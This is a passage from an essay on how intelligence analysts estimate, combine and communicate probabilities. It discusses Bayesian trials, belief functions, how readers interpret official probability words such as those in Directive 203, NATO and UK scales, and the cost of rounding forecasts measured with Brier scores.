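There was no attack, and for five of the six analysts the calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one. This is weak support for the formula, since any procedure that lowered everyone's estimate would have passed the same test. For the sixth analyst, who had started at 85 percent, the calculated probability stayed above the intuitive one and was therefore further from what happened. The formula combines an analyst's readings of the evidence but cannot correct them.

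Fisk thought more highly of the method as an "accounting system". Before the trial, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check whether this was true. Afterwards, anyone could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign of peace.

The next trial concerned the probability of a major North Vietnamese offensive against the South. It began at the CIA in late 1973, and in February 1974 the board that coordinated the US intelligence agencies ordered a parallel version for the other agencies. Both produced weekly reports until June. According to the CIA (1974) critique, the analysts' attitudes at first ranged from scepticism to "scarcely veiled hostility", but they became confident with numbers, and most spent between half an hour and two hours a week on the work. Their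 intuitive judgements lagged one or two weeks behind the calculated ones. The critique treats this lag as a sign that the method overcomes reluctance to change one's mind, though the analysts may simply have got used to the results they saw charted. The offensive that ended the war came in 1975, and no major offensive came during the trial, so the trial couldn't show whether the method would have given early warning.

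Agencies seldom report what doesn't happen, so the calculated probability stayed the same in weeks when no items came in, even though the silence might have been good news. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a partial remedy for this flaw from the third series, on the Middle East, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976. When necessary, the coordinator added an item on how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur.

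The Middle East panels considered four possibilities for the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack on Israel, an Israeli attack on an Arab state, and an Egyptian repudiation of the disengagement agreement. Analysts sent in items, a coordinator circulated the combined list, and each analyst, working alone, rated every item. In Schweitzer's example, an analyst gives a 10 percent chance to an Israeli offensive against Syria. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a statement is 99 percent likely if an offensive is planned and 80 percent likely if not, which raises the probability of an offensive to 12 percent.

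Ten such statements would raise it to 48 percent if the analyst treated them as independent. Schweitzer therefore told participants to rate only one of any overlapping items. A single judgement of zero would rule a hypothesis out for good, so the coordinators replaced zeros with very small numbers. When the charts identified each analyst's line, a few analysts chose figures to move their own line where they wanted it, so the organisers stopped putting names on the Bayesian charts.

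None of the three kinds of hostilities occurred. Schweitzer found that the calculations moved towards peace sooner than the analysts' intuition did, but conceded that the method's predictive value would be hard to judge until one of the feared events happened.

### Why the practice did not spread

Analysts in these trials did supply the numbers, and doing so took a few hours a week at most. The trials couldn't show that the numbers led to better warnings, so there was little to persuade sceptics.

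The method also suited few questions, because it needed mutually exclusive outcomes, a steady flow of information and the kind of event that people visibly prepare for. Schweitzer's printed reports were at least three days old when they reached readers. In a crisis, the analysts needed to rate the evidence were busy writing about the crisis. Heuer thought the work was worthwhile but expected it to remain a very small part of political analysis, because policymakers asked questions such as what would happen in Yugoslavia after Tito's death, which analysts answered with essays.

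Support from senior officials also mattered. Heuer recalls that it "opened many doors" when William Colby, the CIA's director, said he liked the work. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a related experiment at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which began printing percentages in some of its reports in January 1976. Of 750 readers who received a questionnaire, 128 replied, and a majority of them favoured the numbers. The practice continued until at least August 1977, but it faded after the senior officials who had wanted it left that year. Interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little demand for explicit scales, and some analysts worried about false precision. One CIA analyst came back from a course on such methods and found no interest in applying them in the office.

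### 395 items and no statistics

Kadane and Schum's study of the Sacco and Vanzetti case tests whether anyone can supply the probabilities for a large body of evidence. It uses 226 items of evidence from more than 2,200 pages of trial transcript and 169 from later publications. An unstructured model of the 164 directly relevant items alone would need a 50-digit number of probabilities.

Kadane and Schum first used Wigmore's method to build the arguments from the prosecutors' standpoint, and divided them into 28 sectors, each about one issue. The prosecution had to prove three things, and the only one in dispute was that Sacco, with Vanzetti's help, had intentionally shot the guard. The sector on what Sacco was doing at the time of the shooting has seven directly relevant items, two from prosecution witnesses and five from the defence. They could write out the formulas for small groups like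 this, as they did for Pelser and Wade, and they used network software for the more complex ones.

None of the probabilities had statistics behind them. Schum argues that the 231 ancillary items took their place. Pelser's hit rate isn't a frequency, but it isn't a guess either, because a colleague's testimony that Pelser dived under a workbench bears directly on it. With the invented figures used earlier for Pelser and a base rate of 20 percent, the effect of the workbench is easy to calculate. Suppose that under the bench he would have testified as he did 10 percent of the time, whoever was outside:

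| Chance that Pelser was under the workbench | Probability that Sacco fired, after Pelser's testimony |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 100% | 20% |

A table like this is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes as the analyst varies an uncertain input. Kadane and Schum used such analyses to tell what Schum calls different "stories" about the case, each based on beliefs that one kind of reader might hold, instead of giving a single answer. Someone with a 50 percent doubt about Pelser's position reaches nearly the same result as someone who believes it, so it isn't worth arguing over whether that doubt should be 40 or 50 percent.

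The study shows that experts can quantify a big case without statistics, but not that an analyst could do so on a short deadline. The accuracy of the result can't be scored because nobody knows for certain who shot Berardelli.

### Intervals

Varying one input at a time leaves open how far to vary it. Freeling (1981), in *Alternate Theories of Belief and the Implications for Incoherence*, observes that the standard theory, strictly applied, doesn't allow analysts to ask what would happen if a person's probability were slightly different, because it assumes that the probability is an exact number. Freeling treats theories of imprecise probability as a formal justification for what practitioners already did.

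The simplest of these theories replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) explains that the theory represents the analyst's beliefs as the set of all probability functions within those limits and applies Bayes' rule to each. The limits have to be coherent, so three rival explanations cannot each have a lower limit of 55 percent.

Suppose an analyst can give only the words of Directive 203. It is "very unlikely" (5–20 percent) that a sect is armed, "likely" (55–80 percent) that an informant will report weapons if it is, and "very unlikely" (5–20 percent) that the informant will report them if it isn't. The lowest possible answer combines the lowest base rate and detection rate with the highest false-report rate, 0.05 × 0.55 / (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.20), or 13 percent. The highest does the reverse. If further independent informants have the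 same limits, the results are:

| Reports | Using the middle of each band | Using the whole bands |
|---|---|---|
| one | 44% | 13–80% |
| two | 81% | 28–98% |
| three | 96% | 52–99.9% |

A reader who sees only "44 percent" can't tell that the analyst's own words are consistent with anything from 13 to 80 percent. After three reports, though, the sect is probably armed whatever the exact figures, so the analyst doesn't need to settle them. But the interval is often too wide to act on. If a minister would order a raid at 50 percent, a range of 13 to 80 doesn't settle whether to order it. The limits also look as exact as the numbers they replaced, and the interval doesn't show that the analyst may find the middle values much more believable than those at the ends.

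### Belief functions and subjective logic

Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, let the analyst assign some probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it between them. Suppose an informant who is reliable with probability 0.6 reports that a sect is armed. The report is true if the informant is reliable and is no evidence either way otherwise, so the analyst assigns 0.6 to "armed" and the other 0.4 to "armed or unarmed". The belief that the sect is armed is then 0.6, and the belief that it is unarmed is zero. With ordinary probabilities, a 0.6 probability that the sect is armed would require a 0.4 probability that it is unarmed.

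Now a second, independent informant, reliable with probability 0.5, reports that the sect is unarmed. There are four cases:

| | Second informant reliable (0.5) | Second informant unreliable (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First informant reliable (0.6) | 0.30, contradiction | 0.30, armed |
| First informant unreliable (0.4) | 0.20, unarmed | 0.20, unassigned |

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.30 and divides each remaining value by their total, 0.70. The belief in "armed" becomes 0.43 and in "unarmed" 0.29. Because the two reports leave the other 0.29 unassigned, the probability of weapons could lie between 43 and 71 percent.

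The calculation includes no base rate, which is attractive unless somebody knows one, in which case the omission is dangerous. If the analyst combines the first report with a base rate of 10 percent by the same rule, the result is 22 percent with nothing unassigned, the same as Bayes' rule gives with a likelihood ratio of 2.5. More hypotheses mean more work, because the analyst may assign belief to any group of them, and five hypotheses form 31 groups. Discarding contradictions can also mislead. In an example like one Zadeh used against the rule, one source gives 99 percent to theft of the canister and 1 percent to misplacement, while another gives 99 percent to use in a project and 1 percent to misplacement. The rule then gives 100 percent to misplacement by the staff. Freeling saw advantages in treating belief functions as a theory of evidence, but concluded that nobody had solved the problem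 of getting the numbers from people.

Computer scientist Audun Jøsang's subjective logic represents an opinion with degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1, plus a base rate. The uncertainty is the part assigned to neither belief nor disbelief. The probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. In the usual form, r observations for a statement and s against it give a belief of r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2).

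This separates Keynes's two analysts, who both say 50 percent. With a base rate of one half, the analyst who knows nothing has an uncertainty of 1. The analyst with fifty reports on each side has a belief of 0.49, a disbelief of 0.49 and an uncertainty of 0.02. One more favourable report raises the first analyst's probability to 67 percent and leaves the second's at about 50 percent.

The analyst has to make three judgements instead of one, because two of the degrees fix the third and the base rate is also needed. The count of observations has a clear meaning for an informant with a track record, but for a one-off event, such as a sect's first attempt at making gas, the analyst has to invent it. Combining opinions along a chain also involves approximation, because the exact result usually isn't another opinion of the same form.

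### How much roughness matters

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if rough inputs gave nearly the same conclusions as exact ones. Malcolm Pradhan, Max Henrion and colleagues tested this in 1996 with networks for diagnosing diseases of the liver and bile ducts. They added random noise to the probabilities and changed the numbers that stood for the experts' verbal ratings. Even large changes reduced diagnostic performance only modestly. Agnieszka Oniśko and Marek Druzdzel later rounded the probabilities in seven medical networks to coarser and coarser scales. Accuracy fell very little as long as no probability became zero, a problem Schweitzer's coordinators also had to avoid. In the car-diagnosis experiment with ranks, this tolerance for rough inputs was limited when faults were common.

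These results are encouraging for analysts who can say only "about 70 percent". But they measure how often a network identifies the right disease over many cases, and a ranking can stay correct despite errors that would badly distort a single probability. The networks tested also had a sound structure. In the Cuban replay, deciding which reports counted as one event may have mattered more than whether a likelihood ratio was 1.2 or 1.5.

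Rough figures are good enough except when the probabilities are small. An informant's false-report rate is often small, and in the sect example it mattered more than the detection rate. An analyst with an hour to work on the numbers should spend most of it estimating how often the informant would report weapons that aren't there.

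## What do readers take the official probability words to mean?

Even if a tool combines its grades correctly, the reader still has to understand the final word as the analyst meant it. In experiments, people broadly agree on the order of the official words. But without seeing the percentages, they take a word to mean a probability outside its official band about four times in ten.

### Reading Directive 203

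Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the bands in Directive 203 on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, such as a judgement that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared twice. For every sentence, participants gave the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability they thought the report's authors had in mind. The experimenters divided them at random into four groups:

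| Where the group could see the official band | Average overlap with the band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| in a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| in a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is the range shared by the reader's interpretation and the official band, divided by the total range the two cover. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15 percent shares 10 points with the official 5–20 percent, out of a total of 19, and scores 53 percent. This measure penalizes readers who give narrow ranges. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–70 percent scores only 40 percent, even though that range is entirely inside the official 55–80 percent. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, report that a fairer measure raised the scores of all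 four groups and that the brackets kept their advantage.

The link and the pop-up had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the participants used them. Those who opened the linked table looked at it for an average of only two of the eight sentences. Readers of intelligence reports are in a similar position to the group with the link, because the table is usually not in the sentence they are reading.

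Of the participants, 809 also gave figures for all seven of the directive's terms shown without a sentence. Their figures for "roughly even chance" matched the directive's band almost perfectly. They put "almost no chance" too high and "almost certainly" too low, and both bands are only 4 points wide. Their average best estimate for "likely" was 75 percent, compared with 73 percent when the word appeared in a sentence.

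Both figures are inside the directive's band for "likely" but above Co-Arg's, which ends at 70 percent. If the Hakka tree returns "likely" and the report omits the percentages, an average reader will think the conclusion is stronger than the grade means.

### The curve behind a word

A best estimate doesn't show the range of percentages a word covers, so psychologists measure that range with a curve showing how well the word fits each percentage, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. The curve is a fuzzy set of the kind Zadeh described. In one method, the experimenter shows a person two partly red circles, each standing for the chance that a spinning pointer will stop on red, and asks which circle fits "likely" better and by how much. In another, the person rates how well the word fits each of a series of percentages. A quicker method takes the person's lowest, best and highest values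 for the word and draws a triangle through them.

Suppose a reader says that "likely" runs from 55 to 90 percent and fits 70 best, while "very likely" runs from 70 to 95 and fits 85 best. The triangles then give these values:

| Probability | How well "likely" fits | How well "very likely" fits |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 79% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 85% | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The curves cross just below 79 percent, where both words fit fairly well. Between 70 and 90 percent this reader could accept either word. The official bands do not overlap, so "likely" fits perfectly up to 80 percent and not at all above it.

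Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, report that most people's curves are wide. When people gave the lowest and highest probability that a word could mean, the typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". The curves also differ in shape between people. For "very good chance", 44 percent of the curves peaked before certainty, and another 44 percent kept rising towards it, meaning that the phrase fit better the more certain something was. The curves also help to predict behaviour, such as how much a person will bid on a lottery whose odds someone else has described in words.

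Curves can also show whether readers treat two words as different. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 percentages fitted eight official terms. The average curves for "likely" and "probably" were almost the same, as the US table intends. The curves for "very likely" and "almost certainly" were also almost the same, with average peaks at 82.9 and 83.5 percent, although the table separates these terms.

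The George Mason tools also treat "very likely" and "almost certain" as different grades, so readers like these might not notice a change from one to the other. The sample was small, though, and the analysts differed widely. Among 27 British analysts, the peaks were further apart, at 83 and 89 percent.

### The analysts' own vocabulary

Dhami showed 26 analysts at a British intelligence organisation 11 circles, ranging from no black to all black in steps of 10 percent, and asked them to describe in words the chance that a pointer would stop on black. The analysts used 145 different phrases in total. Each used about ten on average, more than the number of steps on any official scale.

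Half of the analysts used "likely", and they applied it to chances from 60 to 80 percent. They used "very likely" for 70 to 90 percent, "unlikely" for 10 to 40, and "possible" for anything from 10 to 60. Nobody wrote "roughly even chance" or "roughly even odds", the directive's only terms for the middle of the scale. They wrote "even chance", "equal" or "50/50" instead. Their usage at work may be even looser, because the circles showed exact probabilities and intelligence questions don't.

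Official committees and working analysts use the words differently, so Ho and colleagues built a scale from analysts' usage. They set the border between neighbouring terms where the Canadian analysts' average curves for the two terms crossed, then tested the scale on the British analysts. It agreed with the British analysts' judgements 79 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the US table and 56 percent for the British table then in use.

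Most of the advantage over the US table came from the ends of the scale. When the researchers left out "remote chance" and "almost certainly", the US table did about as well as theirs. But a table that copies common usage at the ends loses useful distinctions. If "almost certain" covered everything above about 85 percent, an analyst would have no word to distinguish a 1 in 8 chance of being wrong from a 1 in 50 chance, which can matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to order a raid.

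### Context and direction

A word's meaning also depends on what it describes. The US National Weather Service allows its forecasters to use "chance" for rain only when the probability is 30 to 50 percent. Wallsten and Budescu concluded that "meanings cannot be legislated" after describing an experiment in which weather forecasters interpreted the same word in medical sentences. On average, the forecasters took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained to mean 39 percent, but a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu injection to mean 18 percent.

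The forecasters adjusted their reading of the word to the base rate, since sprains are common and deadly reactions to injections are rare. But an intelligence analyst who calls it "likely" that a sect has chemical weapons should already have allowed for how rare such weapons are. A reader who lowers the probability for the same reason counts the base rate twice.

The severity of an outcome may have the opposite effect. In one study of medical scenarios, people read the words as higher probabilities when the outcome was worse, but a study of cancer patients found no such difference. Chemical weapons are both rare and severe, so it's hard to predict which way readers will err.

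Probability words also emphasize either that something may be true or that it may not be. "There is some chance that the sect has chemical weapons" and "It is doubtful that the sect has chemical weapons" could both describe a probability of 20 percent. But the first draws attention to the possibility that the sect has them and sounds like a reason to investigate, while the second draws attention to the possibility that it doesn't and sounds like a reason not to.

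In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, a control group gave the phrases "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" the same percentages. Yet almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words communicated a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers did the opposite. An analyst who is supposed to leave policy to others can therefore give unintended advice through the choice of words.

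An official scale sets whether an analyst describes a probability with a positive or a negative word. Every term in Directive 203 for a probability below 45 percent is negative, so a 40 percent chance of an attack becomes "unlikely". Readers also disagree more about what negative words mean. In the experiment on the directive, the standard deviation of readers' best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and about 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

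Most of Co-Arg's grades are positive, but a reader could easily take "barely likely", its term for 50–55 percent, to mean "hardly likely". The designers mean "only just likely". None of these experiments included the phrase.

### Three official scales

Allied agencies share reports but define the words differently. NATO's 2016 standard has five terms: "highly unlikely" (below 10 percent), "unlikely" (10–40), "even chance" (40–60), "likely" (60–90) and "highly likely" (above 90). The current British scale is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). It has seven ranges, with gaps of about five points between most of them. The same probability can get three different descriptions:

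| Probability | United States | NATO | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | very likely | likely | highly likely |
| 78% | likely | likely | between "likely" and "highly likely" |
| 57% | likely | even chance | likely |
| 42% | unlikely | even chance | realistic possibility |
| 15% | very unlikely | unlikely | highly unlikely |

The disagreement matters most at 42 percent, where an American report would tell the reader not to expect the event, a NATO report would be neutral, and a British report would suggest taking it seriously. The gaps in the British scale matter less if analysts round to the nearest five percent, as the scale's "approximately" signs imply. But "realistic possibility" stops just below 50 percent and "likely" starts at about 55, so the scale has no term for exactly 50 percent.

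The UK government states that academic research informed the scale and that the terms fit an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. A large quiz gives a way to check. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes how more than 5,000 volunteers gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the median answers and the range that covers the middle 80 percent of them. In this table, the official bands are beside them:

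| Term | Median answer | Middle 80 percent of answers | Britain | United States | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 10–20% | not used | below 10% |
| unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 25–35% | 20–45% | 10–40% |
| realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 40–50% | not used | not used |
| likely | 75% | 60–85% | 55–75% | 55–80% | 60–90% |
| highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | 80–90% | not used | above 90% |

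For all five terms, the median answer was at the outer edge of the British band or beyond it. "Realistic possibility" did worst, with the widest spread of the 19 phrases and a median 10 points above the top of its band. None of Dhami's 26 analysts had used the phrase, but Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, used it in public assessments of Russia's war in Ukraine.

NATO's bands fit the medians best, but mainly because they are wide ("likely" covers 30 percentage points). More than half of all quiz answers were multiples of ten. The borders of NATO's bands are all multiples of ten too, so many readers' figures fall exactly on the border between two terms.

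The volunteers were mostly well-educated native speakers of English, and they judged the phrases on their own rather than in sentences, so the quiz can't show how a minister would read a particular report. The quiz is still a fair test of a claim about average readers, and the British scale mostly fails it.

### Words, numbers or both

One argument for using words is that many people prefer them. In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu report, 65 percent preferred to express uncertainty in words. Like intelligence analysts, they found words easier and more natural, and they generally preferred them unless an opinion rested on solid evidence. Vagueness may also help a group, because people who interpret a forecast differently will act differently, so some of them are likely to do the right thing.

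People seem to reason about as well in words as in numbers. One psychologist claimed that they reason better in words, but closer comparisons did not support this. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, adds that decision-makers often lack the background to interpret an analysis and need its bottom-line meaning in context. For example, a busy minister may find "probably armed, so plan for it" more useful than a bare percentage.

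These advantages mostly benefit the speaker. In the same survey, 70 percent preferred to receive other people's estimates as numbers, and 35 percent wanted to give words but get numbers. Their preference makes sense, since they know that other people use the words differently. Analysts who worry about false precision can avoid it by writing "about 70 percent" or "60 to 80 percent". Unlike "likely", a range shows how rough the judgement is.

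Mandel and Irwin compared words, numbers and both together, using 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. Participants first saw NATO's table. They then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, which called it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Some participants saw only the word, some saw the word with its range, and some saw only the range. These are the results for the 902 who had seen the full table:

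| Format | Average overlap with NATO's band | Best estimates inside the band | Best estimates of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| word only | 40% | 40% | 23% |
| word and range | 72% | 69% | 6% |
| range only | 75% | 69% | 3% |

People whose forecast used only words gave "likely" and "unlikely" almost the same median, close to 50 percent, moments after seeing the table. The forecast's wording may explain some of this, since "half will survive" could mean exactly half or at least half. This ambiguity can't explain the gap between the groups, because they all read about the same event. About one in nine people in the words-only group gave roughly 50 percent for their lowest, best and highest estimates. Mandel and Irwin suggest that these people may be unable to translate a probability word into a number.

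The experiment also tested whether putting percentages in the table helps readers. Some of the people who saw only words got a table that listed the terms in order, without percentages. Their average overlap was 33 percent, compared with 40 percent for those whose table included percentages, and their best estimates were not reliably worse. The George Mason designers added percentages to the grades on their scale between 2013 and 2018. The experiment suggests that this change helps readers very little unless the percentages also appear in the sentence that states the conclusion.

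Numbers score high partly because of the test's design, since someone who reads "60–90%" only has to repeat it. More surprisingly, three in ten best estimates still fell outside the range. The scores also measure understanding, not the quality of the decisions that follow.

When a report prints the official band after the word, as in "likely (55–80%)", a reader may think the band describes the analyst's uncertainty about this particular case. The band defines the word, so an analyst who believes the probability is 57 percent and one who believes it is 78 percent would print the same band. Mandel and Irwin therefore recommend dropping the words and letting analysts give their own figure or range. Figures can be ambiguous too, because "70 percent" may mean exactly, roughly or at least 70.

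Between 2004 and 2011, Alan Barnes had the analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit keep the probability words and add a figure out of ten, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". These analysts had worried about false precision, but Wintle and colleagues report that they grew used to the figures. Barnes thought the figures made people pay more attention to the judgements. This is a manager's account of his own reform, not an experiment, but the format does avoid the problem with the brackets, because the figure is the analyst's own estimate.

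## What goes wrong when a grade is used as a number?

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. "Very likely" comes above "likely", but the distance between them is undefined, so an analyst can't work out whether two "likely" findings outweigh one "very likely" finding. To add or multiply grades, somebody has to choose numbers for them, and the result can depend on which numbers they choose.

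### Two ways to number five words

Suppose an analyst ranks two sects by how dangerous they are. The analyst grades each sect's expertise and intent on the five-word TIACRITIS scale, gives every word a number, and adds the numbers. The words, from "no support" to "certain", could be numbered 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 0, 5, 6, 7, 8.

| | Expertise | Intent | Sum with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Sum with 0, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
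|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sect A | almost certain | no support | 3 | 7 |
| Sect B | likely | likely | 2 | 10 |

Both numberings keep the words in the right order, but A ranks higher under one and B under the other, and there is no basis in the words for choosing either numbering.

The minimum rule avoids this problem. It grades A "no support" and B "likely" whatever numbers stand for the words, because it uses only their order. The maximum rule and the median of three team members' grades are equally stable. These rules can still give wrong answers, but their results don't depend on an arbitrary numbering, as do those of the averages and weighted sums that the 2011 version of the George Mason tools offered.

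Probabilities can be added because their units have a fixed meaning. If there is a 30 percent chance that someone stole the canister and a 20 percent chance that the staff misplaced it, there is a 50 percent chance that one or the other happened. Adding "likely" to "likely" means nothing until each word has a probability, and even then those probabilities have to be accurate.

### From ranks to percentages

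Tecuci and colleagues, who argued in 2013 that numerical biases hardly apply to TIACRITIS, also held that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov himself limited his standard axioms of probability to cases where people can find probabilities by counting. On this view, "likely" is a rank. If only 25 of 100 hypotheses graded "likely" turned out to be true, a defender could still say that the evidence for the 100 was better than the evidence for hypotheses graded "no support".

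Co-Arg's designers gave up that defence when they attached percentages to the grades. Their 2018 training course gives the sample conclusion "It is likely (55-70%) that Hakka has chemical weapons." If that is a statement of probability, 55 to 70 of every 100 such conclusions should be true, and anyone with a record of outcomes could check. The minimum rule can return this grade when the correct figure is 17 to 34 percent, so it would often fail the check.

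Boicu and colleagues still describe the system as using Baconian probabilities with fuzzy qualifiers. But a Baconian grade reflects how many tests a claim has passed, and claims that have passed four tests out of six might be true 55 percent of the time or 95 percent of the time. Finding the right band for a grade would require counting how often claims with that grade turn out to be true. Co-Arg instead takes its bands from the table in Directive 203, which shows analysts which word to use for a probability they already have in mind.

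The mismatch is clearest when there is no evidence. On the Baconian scale, a claim and its denial can then both have a grade of zero, which Co-Arg would label "lacking support (0–50%)". But the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100%, so if neither is above 50%, both must be exactly 50%. If the ranges are read literally, an analyst who knows nothing about a sect has put the probability that it is armed at exactly 50%, even if such sects are almost never armed.

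The same band also covers hypotheses with very different probabilities. If one list of 100 sects contains one armed sect and another list of 100 contains 49, then without further evidence the hypothesis that a given sect is armed is "lacking support" for every sect on both lists. An official deciding where to send inspectors would treat the two lists very differently.

The designers can reply that the analyst should grade the denial too. It is "almost certain (95–99%)" that a sect on the first list is unarmed, but only "barely likely (50–55%)" that a sect on the second list is. A report that graded both the claim and its denial would distinguish probabilities below 50 percent as finely as those above it.

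Grading the denial takes extra work, though. When a hypothesis is improbable only because such things are rare, the analyst may have no evidence for its denial unless they enter the base rate as an item of evidence. The difference can also disappear higher in the tree. The minimum rule grades "Hakka develops chemical weapons" as "lacking support" whether Hakka's chance of having the expertise is 1 percent or 49 percent. To preserve the difference, the analyst has to build a second argument, from Hakka's lack of expertise to its lack of weapons.

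### The price of rounding

The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal once asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. Scoring forecasts is one way to answer. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the paper's example, a forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by a certain date scores 0.16 if that happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

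Now suppose that a forecaster is calibrated, so that events given a probability p happen with that frequency. The forecaster's report replaces p with m, the midpoint of a band. The event happens with probability p and gives a score of (1 − m)², and otherwise the score is m². The expected score is:

p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m² = p(1 − p) + (p − m)²

The term p(1 − p) would be there even without rounding, because the forecaster can't know the outcome. Rounding p to m therefore adds (p − m)². Writing 60 percent when the right figure is 70 adds 0.01 on average, which answers Lowenthal's question.

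If the probabilities in a band are spread evenly, the average cost is the square of the band's width divided by 12. For Co-Arg's grades, the costs are:

| Grade | Band | Midpoint | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lacking support | 0–50% | 25% | 0.0208 | 0.0625 |
| barely likely | 50–55% | 52.5% | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| likely | 55–70% | 62.5% | 0.0019 | 0.0056 |
| more than likely | 70–80% | 75% | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
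| very likely | 80–95% | 87.5% | 0.0019 | 0.0056 |
| almost certain | 95–99% | 97% | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

The grade "lacking support" accounts for most of the information that Co-Arg's scale loses. Its loss is about eleven times that of the next worst grades.

Rounding can help a forecaster who isn't calibrated. Suppose events that an analyst calls 99 percent probable happen 90 percent of the time. Replacing 99 with 93 lowers the expected score by 0.0072, because 93 is closer to the actual frequency. So whether coarse words do harm in practice depends on how good the original numbers were.

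### 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tested this on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 1,832 volunteers and 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The volunteers gave percentages, and the researchers rounded each one to the midpoint of its band and compared the scores before and after. They tried the seven bands of Directive 203, seven equal bands, three equal bands and two equal bands. The three bands represented low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. The two bands represented phrases like "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

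The table gives the average increase in the Brier score. Superforecasters are the best 2 percent of each year's participants.

| Forecasts rounded to | Everyone | Untrained people working alone | Trained people in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's bands | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| seven equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| three equal bands | 11.8% | 5.9% | 17.8% | 236.1% |
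| two equal bands | 31.4% | 15.0% | 48.6% | 562.0% |

Every kind of rounding made the average forecast worse, but the official US bands made little difference for most people. They do better than seven equal bands because they are narrow at the ends, where rounding can hurt a good forecaster most. The enormous figures for superforecasters arise partly because their scores were so small to begin with that a small absolute increase is a large proportional one. For example, rounding a well-founded 98 percent to 75 worsens the expected score from about 0.02 to 0.07.

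The volunteers' precision also had limits. The researchers worked out the fewest equal bands to which each person's forecasts could be rounded without detectably reducing accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about 11, more than the seven official terms but far fewer than the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. Among the other forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts to seven equal bands slightly improved the score on the median question, as it would if those forecasts were overconfident.

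After controlling for forecasting skill, education, numeracy and cognitive style barely predicted who benefited from precision. This contradicts the view, which Kent's "poets" might hold, that precision is useful only to people who are good with numbers. An hour of training in probability and working in a team both helped.

These results may not apply to an agency's own questions. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. The results were much the same for shorter and longer periods within the tournament, but none of the questions looked many years ahead. A forecaster asked about the next decade may have little evidence beyond base rates, and the difference between 60 and 65 percent may then be noise that rounding would remove without losing accuracy. The tournament also included only questions about future events with clear outcomes, while the question about Hakka concerns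 the present, and its answer may never be known. Friedman and colleagues expect people to judge the present more precisely than the future, but they had no data on it.

The test probably understates the loss in one respect. Everyone in it forecast in numbers, which were rounded as if readers took each word to mean the exact midpoint of its band. Real readers often take an official word to mean a probability outside its band.

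### Arithmetic with words

Analysts' customers also have to combine several judgements, and words make that harder. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. The groups ranged from 26 to 343 people and included intelligence analysts. People given single figures, such as 0.75, were more accurate and more coherent than those given words such as "likely". This was partly because people calculated with the figures but were more inclined to guess with words.

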